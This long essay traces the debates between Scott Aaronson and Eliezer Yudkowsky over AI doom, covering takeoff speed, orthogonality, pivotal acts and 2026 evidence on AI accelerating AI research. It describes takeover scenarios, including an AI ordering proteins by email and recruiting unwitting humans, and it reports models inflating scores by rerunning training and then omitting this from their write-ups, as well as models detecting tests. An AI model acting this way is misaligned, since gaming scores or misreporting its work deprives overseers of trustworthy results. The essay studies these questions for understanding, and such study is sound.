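# Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI Doom

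## The two men, the doom argument, and their first debates (2008 to 2013)

Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have publicly debated since about 2008 whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing. He has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized since 2005. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist and essayist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after 2012. MIRI works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity want.

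According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason, between 2006 and 2009. A community whose members call themselves rationalists grew up around the essays, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on the forum LessWrong. Many of them also read Aaronson. He told Filan (2023), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had dealt with them from the beginning and had neither wholeheartedly endorsed their worldview nor dismissed it.

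### The argument for doom

"Doom" here means that a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone. Yudkowsky has argued for decades that this is where AI research leads, at such length that critics have had trouble finding the argument in one piece. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, had found no clear logical argument anywhere, and so had to construct one himself. In outline it runs like this:

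1. Superintelligence is possible. Physics allows an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and if research continues somebody will build one.
2. Its goals need not be ours. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips.
3. Most goals make humans an obstacle or a resource. In a 2023 discussion whose transcript Aaronson posted, Yudkowsky explained why a much smarter AI that is merely indifferent to us would probably leave us dead. Humans take up space, use resources, and might build a second AI to compete with the first. Or the AI builds so many power plants that the surface of the Earth gets too hot for people.
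4. The first failure is final. Engineers normally learn from accidents. With a superintelligence, Yudkowsky wrote in his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."

Goertzel's reconstruction also included a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow transition would let people learn from smaller failures first.

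Someone could accept all four steps and still think the machine is a thousand years away, because none of the steps includes a date. Aaronson's early replies were largely about timing.

### Aaronson's case in 2008

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 advances in AI and other fields would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. He called this the Singularity, and he was cheerful about it. In his 2008 response, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson granted that such a future was compatible with the known laws of physics, but human-level AI looked to him like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He said he would salute machines with originality, humor and wit if they one day made humans obsolete. At this stage he does not seem to have had in mind a worthless successor, such as a paperclip maximizer.

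Aaronson's main reason for not working on the problem came from complexity theory. Researchers in that field can often state a question perfectly and know exactly what would count as an answer, yet have no clue how to find it. Years of this taught him to replace a hopeless question with an easier one that somebody would have to answer first anyway. He also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He wrote that a few people should worry about the Singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids, and that this leaves the rest of us freer to do other things. His own time in AI included programming for Cornell's robot soccer team, where he learned "a great deal about how to make robots pass a ball" but little about the nature of intelligence.

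He also brought in the Doomsday Argument. If humanity had billions of years ahead, people alive now would be among the very earliest humans. That would be a strange coincidence, so perhaps the future is shorter than we hope. Aaronson used this only as a check on optimism, but it is an odd argument to use against Yudkowsky, since it favors an early end. Michael Vassar, who became president of the Singularity Institute the next year, made a similar point in the comments, saying the argument should lead Aaronson to take more seriously any technology that could cause actual extinction.

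One of Aaronson's objections was about superintelligence itself. He doubted that future AIs could be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Above a low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory, so he expected we could follow even a vastly faster mind by replaying history in extreme slow motion. I don't think this helps much against doom.

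Aaronson allowed that a machine could think ten thousand times faster than its opponents. Such a machine could beat them even if they were able to understand it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that nobody can time fundamental breakthroughs, and that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of "AI's key" for positive knowledge that AI was difficult and far away. He said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and had looked the same when they were five years away. Aaronson answered that he had offered only a guess, and that physicists in the 1930s had been fairly quick to see that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium-enrichment factory. Vassar disputed this history, saying that as late as 1939 most physicists thought a chain reaction was impossible. Aaronson suspected that most of his disagreement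 with Yudkowsky lay in the word "key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer, with "a million little keys", each of which opens a door onto more little keys.

Vassar also pointed out a tension in the post. Aaronson had said that distant goals tend to change beyond recognition, but had then predicted centuries of steady progress toward one of them. He responded by adding a phrase about "the obvious potential for black swans along the way". His critics had the stronger argument here, because poor information about AI is a reason to spread predictions over a wide range of dates, including early ones.

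His other objection has lasted better. When a reader asked whether anyone could even prepare for the Singularity, Aaronson said that this was the question. If it was centuries off, he asked, how could we know what to do, or whether our preparations would do more harm than good? Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that nobody could be sure it was centuries off, and that if we failed to get it right the first time, we would have no chance to reconsider. Aaronson said he understood the argument but still doubted how much thinking at such an early stage would help.

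In a 2025 post named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that he wished he had started worrying about AI sooner. Yet in the comments he stood by his 2008 question, "even supposing you're right, what exactly do you want me to do about it?" He added that Yudkowsky's warnings had interested rich and powerful people in human-level AI and had played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. If he was right, the worry that preparations could do harm was a good one.

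### The 2009 video debate

The two men debated in 2009 on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for recorded video conversations. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologized to his readers in case the two had agreed too much. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) later announced that the institute's volunteers had transcribed the conversation.

They agreed on a good deal. Neither thought that physics ruled out machines smarter than people. Aaronson has since said that mundane things like the brain's energy supply and the width of the birth canal have limited human intelligence, and that computers needn't share these limits. But Yudkowsky expected such machines within decades, while Aaronson thought they might take thousands of years. Aaronson also doubted that a small group in a basement would make the decisive advance, because science doesn't usually progress that way.

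One of Aaronson's readers objected to the thousand-year figure and asked what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do within twenty years. Aaronson answered, "Write your comment," which ChatGPT could do thirteen years later.

The rest of the debate concerned quantum mechanics. Quantum theory describes a particle as being in a combination of several states at once, yet anyone who measures it sees only one. According to the many-worlds interpretation, the other outcomes also happen, each in its own branch of reality with its own copy of the observer. Yudkowsky considers this interpretation plainly correct, while Aaronson takes it seriously but doesn't consider it settled.

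A reader complained that the dispute was pointless, since all the interpretations predict the same results for any experiment we can do in the foreseeable future. Aaronson disagreed. He said that Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation, had led to the Bell inequality (a test that separates quantum physics from a large class of more commonsense theories), and that many-worlds had led to quantum computing. The interpretations might even predict different results if somebody could put a brain into a superposition, a combination of states like the particle's. Yudkowsky had another reason to care about the dispute, which became clearer when the two met again.

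### Proofs and prisoners at MIT

In October 2013 Aaronson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invited Yudkowsky there to speak on "Recursion in Rational Agents". Over 200 people came. In *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*, Aaronson called the talk "basically excellent", and his long review in the comments describes its two parts.

The first part dealt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Yudkowsky's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code and search for mathematical proofs about each other's behavior. Two such programs, A and B, could each follow the rule of cooperating if and only if there is a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the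 other will cooperate.

This looks circular, because A depends on a proof about B, which depends on a proof about A. It seems just as consistent for both searches to fail as to succeed. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which happens. Let S be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then so does "B cooperates", and so does "A cooperates", since each is half of S.
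2. By their rules, A and B then both cooperate. So if S has a proof, S is true, and this reasoning is simple enough to carry out within arithmetic itself.
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S", it also proves S outright.
4. So S has a proof. Each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

The third step is the surprising one. To prove it, we construct a sentence L equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S", using logicians' standard trick for building sentences that refer to themselves. If L has a proof, then arithmetic also proves that L has a proof, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of S. We already have "if S has a proof, then S", so S follows. This shows that if L has a proof, then S, which is just L. So L has a proof, and therefore S is true. The whole argument can be carried out inside arithmetic, so S has a proof as well.

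These programs defect against a program that always defects, because no proof exists that it will cooperate (assuming that arithmetic proves only truths). Yudkowsky also considered a more forgiving program, which cooperates unless there is a proof that the other will defect. Two of these defect against each other, by the same theorem with "defect" in place of "cooperate". His collaborators had written software that works out the result for any such pair, and Yudkowsky called the tournaments "Modal Kombat". Aaronson loved the setup but admitted that he couldn't remember what broad lessons, if any, the contests held.

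The second part was closer to Yudkowsky's real concern. Suppose a program tries to prove that a successor "won't do anything bad" before writing it. Roughly speaking, it can do this if it reasons in a stronger mathematical system than the successor does, with axioms that let it prove the successor's reasoning sound. But then each program can verify only successors that reason in weaker systems, which is a problem for an AI that is supposed to improve itself. If the two systems are equally strong, the first program would have to prove its own system sound. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem implies that a system that endorsed "whatever this system proves is true" for every statement could prove anything. Yudkowsky discussed some ways around this. Aaronson gathered that Yudkowsky was satisfied with none of them and considered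 the problem open.

A reader asked how Yudkowsky had defined "anything bad". Aaronson said the talk had gone through that part too quickly. This is a serious gap if the aim is a safe AI, because proving that a program reasons soundly doesn't show that its goals are good.

Yudkowsky never told the audience why he cared about any of this. According to Aaronson, he cared because he thought the fate of the universe might depend on the solutions to what others would see as fun logic puzzles. Leaving that out may have suited MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held later that month, lists as one reason for concentrating on technical research that it got much more traction with academics than strategic research did. Aaronson confirmed that several colleagues appreciated the results without knowing or caring about the ideology.

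### What they argued about that week

Aaronson had hoped to talk through their disagreements during the visit, and was surprised that their conversations barely touched on AI. They talked instead about cognitive biases, quantum mechanics, whether certain questions in pure mathematics have definite answers, and Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities updated by Bayes' rule.

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky wanted to settle the general rules of reasoning first. If Aaronson accepted the right rules for weighing evidence and judging rival theories, the conclusions about AI would follow. If he wouldn't even grant that Bayesianism and many-worlds were obviously right, there was little point in moving on to harder matters. This is Aaronson's account of Yudkowsky's thinking, but it explains why they spent the week on the foundations of physics when they disagreed about AI doom. Aaronson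 was happy to debate those foundations, and he came away doubting many of the general rules as well as the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them.

Yudkowsky was less certain about the foundations than this suggests. He wrote in the same comment thread that he was in "a state of confessed confusion" about how to reason when theories imply different numbers of observers. Critics of many-worlds ask what it means to call one outcome more probable than another if all of them happen. He answered that every account of how experience confirms a theory has a similar problem.

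Aaronson thought the rationalists' views were coherent once you accepted the premises. His example was the claim that AI had "progressed from zero to lizard-level in a mere half-century". If that claim makes sense, it is perfectly sensible to expect dog-level, monkey-level and human-level AI to follow quickly. Aaronson did not accept it. The claim ranks animals and programs on a single scale, but in 2013 a program could beat any human at chess while no robot could get around a garden like a lizard. Later systems have not passed through the animal levels in order either. That undercuts the idea of a single scale, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far off, since it may arrive sooner if it skips the dog stage.

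He had also just written an 85-page essay, "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine", partly as a principled alternative to what he called "LessWrongism". Rationalists tend to think of a mind as something like a program, which one could copy to another machine without losing anything. Aaronson described one way this could be false, without claiming that brains actually work that way. Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a brain's behavior depends on such microscopic details, then nobody could duplicate a person exactly or predict them perfectly, and it might be impossible even to assign probabilities to some of their choices. The essay is more relevant to uploading and Bayesianism than to doom, because an ordinary digital AI could be copyable and still outthink everyone.

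### Against the mockery

People often ridiculed Yudkowsky in these years, sometimes on Aaronson's blog. After the 2009 debate, a commenter called him "a tool" and sympathized with the bullies who must have beaten him up as a child. Aaronson asked whether the commenter would say the same of a physicist obsessed with string theory. He wrote that being as obsessed with the Singularity as Yudkowsky was would make sense if you believed that it was near and that our actions could affect how it went.

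He did the same in 2013, when a reader linked to a page that mocked the rationalists as awkward, self-important white men who had read too much Ayn Rand. Aaronson said the description probably also fit a significant fraction of the world's great scientists. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had written a critique of Rand, and that many rationalists supported charities that buy malaria nets. He had made jokes himself about the rationalists being a cult, but he answered the charge by saying that their own website hosted detailed arguments against the group and its leader, which would be unusual for a cult.

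Despite this, Aaronson remained just as critical of the ideas. He admitted that Yudkowsky's air of "isn't it obvious that I'm right" had sometimes bothered him too. But he said anyone explaining evolution to a creationist would probably sound just as exasperated, and Yudkowsky considered many-worlds and the Singularity as settled as evolution, though Aaronson did not.

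## How fast, how powerful, and can it be studied now? Orthodox and Reform views

In mid-2022 Aaronson took leave from quantum computing to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He told Filan that he was skeptical of the offer at first because other people knew so much more about AI. But GPT and DALL·E, the company's text and image generators, had amazed him, and he thought AI safety was finally becoming a field where people could make clear progress. That November, in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), he divided people who worry about AI into Orthodox and Reform branches, modelled on those of Judaism. The Orthodox branch consists of Yudkowsky, MIRI and those who agree with them. Aaronson put himself in the Reform branch, along with what he took to be a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

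In the comments, Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more. He thought AI would probably play a role if that happened, because he expected AI to play a role in everything. But he considered people misusing AI a much more likely cause than a paperclip maximizer.

The post listed eight contrasts between the branches. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked at OpenAI at the time, answered all of them in the comments. He accepted four as lopsided but basically right. He said the other four, on takeoff speed, "pivotal acts", the norms of mainstream science and the power of pure intelligence, mischaracterized the Orthodox view. Aaronson thought these corrections were quibbles.

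### How fast takeoff will be

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI good at AI research can help build a better AI, which is better still at research, and so on. Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

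In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his long list of reasons to expect doom, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. After about a day, it had surpassed human knowledge of the game without studying any human matches. This is good evidence that AI doesn't have to slow down when it reaches human ability, but weaker evidence about how fast it will improve. A program can play an enormous number of Go games in a day, while experiments in AI research take time on expensive chips.

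Aaronson agreed that a great deal depends on speed. If a harmless-looking AI could suddenly start plotting against us in secret, he told Filan, "It sounds like we should just give up." His main fear was a "slow-moving trainwreck", in which informed people see the danger decades ahead, as with climate change, but can't align everyone's incentives to prevent it.

Kokotajlo objected that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned much longer takeoffs, such as six months, while Aaronson remembered him talking about hours or days. Both were right, and Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives the range in the classic scenario as "days, weeks, maybe months". Aaronson then proposed calling anything up to a year FOOM and anything over a decade not-FOOM, and placed himself firmly in the not-FOOM camp. Six months is still FOOM by that definition, so Kokotajlo's correction doesn't bring the two sides much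 closer.

When a reader asked whether his view came from complexity theory, Aaronson said no. It just seemed extraordinary to him that anyone could forecast the whole future of civilization from one technology while knowing almost nothing about what else was going on in the world. That is a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one of a slow takeoff. By the time of the Filan interview, he had a more concrete reason for his view. Early versions of GPT had struggled with the most basic math, while later ones could do high school word problems and made the same mistakes as his students. He acknowledged that other abilities had appeared quite suddenly as models grew.

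A slow takeoff could still end in doom. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, described in the comments how people might put AI in charge of more and more because it does everything better and cheaper. They patch each accident and forget about it. Eventually they face "an AI civilization that's already in control of all the machinery" they need to survive. This scenario closely resembles Aaronson's trainwreck.

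### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 researchers could test whether AI was able to speed up its own development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Epoch AI asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. It then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

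Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training and still couldn't match it, so carrying out a good idea seems to be a bottleneck, as well as having one. This favors Aaronson, since an AI that can't do a research project on its own can't get far ahead of human researchers. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

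AI can also speed up research by helping the humans who do it. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

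In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the study.

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
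2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor. Researchers must then work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that the speedup is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

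She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the result is very sensitive to METR's estimate because of the squaring in the second step. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, similar assumptions give a labor speedup of about three before the third step.

On balance, this evidence favors Yudkowsky. If even one leading lab has doubled its pace within a year, mostly because of AI, a takeoff of a decade or more looks much less likely than it did in 2022. But there is no sign yet of a jump within hours or days, and the acceleration has been gradual enough for outsiders to study.

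### How far intelligence alone can reach

Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone involves nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know it is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The bacteria spread around the world, get into people's bloodstreams, and all strike at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so finding a flaw in the plan wouldn't reassure him much.

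He notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes that proteins fold into. They ask this less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. But designing proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory is a much bigger problem and might take many failed experiments.

Aaronson said he had been reading versions of this story for 15 years, and expected the step from the email to the nanobots to contain "enormous bottlenecks", a doubt he still held in 2025. He thought an AI's need for a stable power source, robust ways to act on the physical world, and probably human allies would severely limit it for at least the next century. Some evidence supported this, since AI had turned out to be far better at artistic and intellectual work than at handling physical objects. He also thought an AI that wanted to kill us would mostly have to use known dangers,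 such as pandemics and nuclear weapons, so what we know about preventing those would still be useful.

Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked how well people in 1922 could have predicted what machines would be unable to do in 2022. The question is especially relevant to Aaronson, who told Filan that he couldn't predict what his own field would discover in the next few years.

He also argued that pure intelligence has limits "just like in high school". Several readers replied that charm, leadership and knowing when to fight are in the brain too. Aaronson asked why, then, winners of the Fields Medal (the top prize in mathematics) don't rule the world. He said that if intelligence includes whatever makes people rich and powerful, we might as well talk about "ability to attain wealth and power" instead. Kosoy accepted something close to this, saying that in discussions of AI risk, "intelligence"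 has always meant the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. I think the readers were right. The example of Fields medalists shows only that mathematical talent isn't enough, and nobody is proposing a superintelligence that is good only at math.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the Orthodox have never denied that an AI needs electricity and factories. They think a smart enough AI could get them fairly easily, by playing dumb, pretending to be nice, and then persuading people or hacking computers. He suggested that the real disagreement might be over how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies. This is a better way to put it, because the nanobots matter less if an AI can recruit people and use their hands and laboratories.

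Aaronson guessed that AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad humans would arrive decades before AI that could do it alone. Kokotajlo guessed that the gap would be about one year, with roughly a 5% chance that humans would destroy the world during it. On Aaronson's estimate, it makes sense to spend the next few decades worrying mainly about misuse, but on Kokotajlo's there is hardly time to treat misuse as a separate problem.

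Some readers of *AGI Ruin* doubted that raw intelligence explains human power. One argued that we dominate chimpanzees mainly because we accumulate culture and coordinate through language. Since humans already do both, this reader said, the first human-level AIs should have a smaller advantage over us than we have over other animals. Another reader replied that AIs might coordinate far better than we do, since they could copy themselves and read each other's source code, like the programs in Yudkowsky's MIT talk. A third answered that AIs wouldn't necessarily be able to share their thoughts unless somebody trained them to.

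### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be enough for one careful company to build a safe superintelligence, because about two years later five others would be able to build a dangerous one. The first company would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else, such as destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses the example to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that could do it would also be powerful enough to kill everyone, so weak, safe systems couldn't do it.

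Aaronson worried that such an act might cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox worry about that too, but expect someone to build a misaligned AI if nobody acts. He preferred a gentler example, in which a limited AI helps upload the minds of alignment researchers so they can think faster. He also thought the term had done more harm than good, because it gives people an excuse to build more powerful AI.

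Aaronson answered that talking about pivotal acts doesn't help, because we know so little about what a useful one would be. He agreed that experts should save the world in secret if that were the only way to save it. But before believing he was in that situation, he would remind himself "about 500 times" that he was running on corrupted hardware, Yudkowsky's phrase for the way human brains make grabbing power feel justified. Aaronson told Filan that the Orthodox emphasis on secrecy was one reason he had kept his distance, since secrecy lets wrong assumptions go uncorrected.

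### Whether weak systems teach anything about strong ones

According to Aaronson, a science needs data or a clear mathematical theory to make progress, because researchers can use either one to find out when they are wrong and have to try a different path. Quantum computing had almost no interesting experiments for decades, but it had an excellent theory. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has little theory but an enormous amount of data. Aaronson told Filan that he had stayed away from AI alignment for so long because it had neither until language models provided some data.

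Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a way to watermark AI text. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability *p*. His scheme uses a secret key and the preceding text to also give each token a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). To a reader, each token still seems to come up with probability *p*, but someone with the key can detect that the text contains unusually many tokens with a high *r*.

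This could help catch cheating students and propagandists, but it is a long way from stopping a superintelligence. Aaronson argued that the first is a step toward the second, because if we can't even stop GPT from giving bomb-making advice, we can hardly expect to align something smarter than us. That is a good reason to work on the easy problem first, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work on the hard one.

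Yudkowsky thinks many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. He agrees that we can learn all sorts of things from those systems. But he thinks the first failure with a dangerous AI would be the last, so we have to train an AI while it is still too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behavior carries over. One problem he expects to appear only later is an AI that deliberately behaves well to fool its programmers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started to fake good behavior.

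Aaronson expected deception to develop gradually, like other abilities. He said that when he asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote code with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. He compared its talent for deceit to roughly that of a preschooler, and expected researchers to be able to study AI at an elementary schooler's level next. Yudkowsky has granted that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would come before one able to hide everything, but perhaps by only two hours. This dispute, too, is partly about takeoff speed.

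Kokotajlo agreed that it is hard to get feedback from reality about dangerous AI, and called this a main reason the Orthodox are so pessimistic. He asked what the failures of an image generator could possibly teach us about controlling a deceptive agent. Aaronson answered with results from language models. A little extra training had suppressed a surprising amount of bad behavior. Researchers had also trained a model to give false answers, then found something like its "true beliefs" by looking inside it.

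Kosoy thought Aaronson had been unfair to Yudkowsky, who had praised some research on existing systems. She also said proving theorems is another way to get feedback, which Aaronson's rule allows. But proving a theorem about idealized programs, like those in the MIT talk, can correct mistakes in the mathematics without showing whether real AIs resemble those programs.

The Epoch experiment looks like a good example of the clumsy, visible deception that Aaronson predicted and hoped to see. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers caught both, but Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was intentional.

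Yudkowsky's worry has some support too, because the output of some recent models includes suspicions that they are being tested. An AI that can recognize a test could behave well only during tests, in which case we would learn little from good results. So far researchers can read these suspicions, but the problem could get worse if later models suspect a test without showing it in their output.

### What would change Aaronson's mind

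When Filan asked Aaronson in 2023 what would make him more worried, one of his answers was an AI that deceived people for its own purposes, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. The inflated scores in the Epoch experiment are a weaker case, because the models were trying to raise the score they had been told to improve.

Aaronson could also join the "doomerist camp" if AI's abilities were trending into a range that we had agreed in advance was dangerous, on a scale that still worked above human level. He said this would be a clear argument for slamming on the brakes, which one could explain to anyone in business or government. He suggested famous open problems in mathematics as a possible measure, since people can check a solution even if they couldn't have found it. He admitted that an AI might also become dangerous in one sudden jump, without warning. In that case he would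 mourn for our civilization, but he didn't think we could have done much, because nobody could have persuaded the world to stop without a reason people could see.

Cotra's extrapolation comes close to the kind of argument he asked for. But there is no agreement on which score is dangerous, and Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

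## Does intelligence bring good goals? The orthogonality dispute

A slow takeoff would give people more time to study AI, but it wouldn't determine a superintelligence's goals. On that question, Yudkowsky relies on the orthogonality thesis, the second step in his argument for doom. If minds instead tend to become morally better as they become smarter, there is much less to fear.

People use the name "orthogonality" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a superintelligence with a worthless goal could exist. Aaronson accepts this, but it implies nothing about how likely we are to build one.

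Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version, that such a mind wouldn't have to be twisted or inefficient. On the reference site Arbital, he imagines aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way and act on the result. It wouldn't need false beliefs or gaps in its understanding of ethics.

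The third claim is that the minds people actually build will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. Someone can accept the other two claims and still deny this one. Similarly, an engineer could design an airliner that flies very well but only in circles, though nobody expects airlines to use one.

### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson rejected the practical claim, writing, "At most, I believe in the Pretty Large Angle Thesis." Orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. If the angle is somewhat smaller, a mind that becomes more intelligent also moves at least a little toward good goals.

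Aaronson agreed that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant and learned people now care mostly about heroin. But he thought it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to that degree. In the usual story, the AI masters moral philosophy better than any human so that it can deceive us, but never uses it to question its goal of making paperclips. Aaronson acknowledged that this was possible but denied that it was "trivial."

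He also doubted that powerful AIs would have a single fixed goal. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful, or as predicting the next token, or as both or neither. If the pursuit of wisdom were among an AI's goals, he was "just enough of a moral realist" to think it wouldn't turn our blood into paperclips. (A moral realist believes that there are moral facts, which a sufficiently wise mind might discover.)

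### Outsiders, education and the war

When rationalist friends kept asking Aaronson why he wasn't more frightened, he answered by restating the case for doom in words a medieval peasant could follow. In his version, an alien may soon become far smarter than we are, and it might be plotting to kill us. Its friendliness so far proves nothing, because it could be biding its time. Unless we can control it completely, we should destroy it first.

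To Aaronson this sounded like the worldview of school bullies, Pol Pot and antisemites through the ages, because he was being asked to fear something for being alien and smart, before it had harmed anyone. He didn't yet know whose side he would take in a war between humans and such an alien. One reader dug up a 1998 statement in which Yudkowsky had gone further, giving his first allegiance to the Singularity over humanity: "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

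Aaronson called this an emotional answer to an emotional question. It is a weak argument, because persecutors were wrong about the people they feared, while whether a superintelligence would be dangerous is still in dispute. A commenter, dankane, added that we don't have to create the alien, and that refusing to is more like deciding not to have children than like bullying a child. Aaronson first answered that keeping nerds from coming into existence also seemed bad. He later wholeheartedly endorsed the right of every person and company not to create a superintelligence.

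He next argued that education had improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, which it would not do if intelligence and goals were unrelated. He thought it had widened people's circles of empathy and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He granted exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who learned how to build nuclear weapons.

This is a reason to doubt that the two are unrelated in humans. Another commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, pointed out that human brains may be set up so that knowledge tends to bring out values we approve of, in which case the human pattern would be weak evidence about other kinds of mind. One reader argued that if intelligence does make people more moral, then AI is dangerous because it lends intelligence to people who haven't acquired the morals that usually come with it.

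Aaronson called the Second World War "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He thought the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. He listed many Allied scientists, including Szilard and Turing, and said that Nazi professors were mostly mediocre, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

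Readers offered many counterexamples. Tom Bouely mentioned Fritz Haber, the great German chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War, and the engineers whose rockets for Hitler were built by slave laborers. Aaronson replied that the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons. That answers the rocket example, in a way, but not Haber, whom he didn't mention.

In the same reply, he said that in his experience kindliness doesn't correlate at all with intelligence or education, but making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does. The point about kindliness is an awkward concession, because if we had to live under a superintelligence, we would want it to be kind.

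Noah, another commenter, objected that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, and that it fought for Stalin, who had purged intellectuals on an enormous scale. Aaronson did not answer this objection. It is a serious problem for his example, since a regime that murdered its intellectuals was among the biggest winners. It is also doubtful that the scientists he listed chose the Allies because the Allies were more moral. Many were Jews, whom the Nazis would have killed. John von Neumann, also on the list, later argued for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

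### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that all of this evidence comes from humans. Humans share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. Reflection that changes a person's values starts from that shared base, so it can't show where reflection would lead a completely alien mind.

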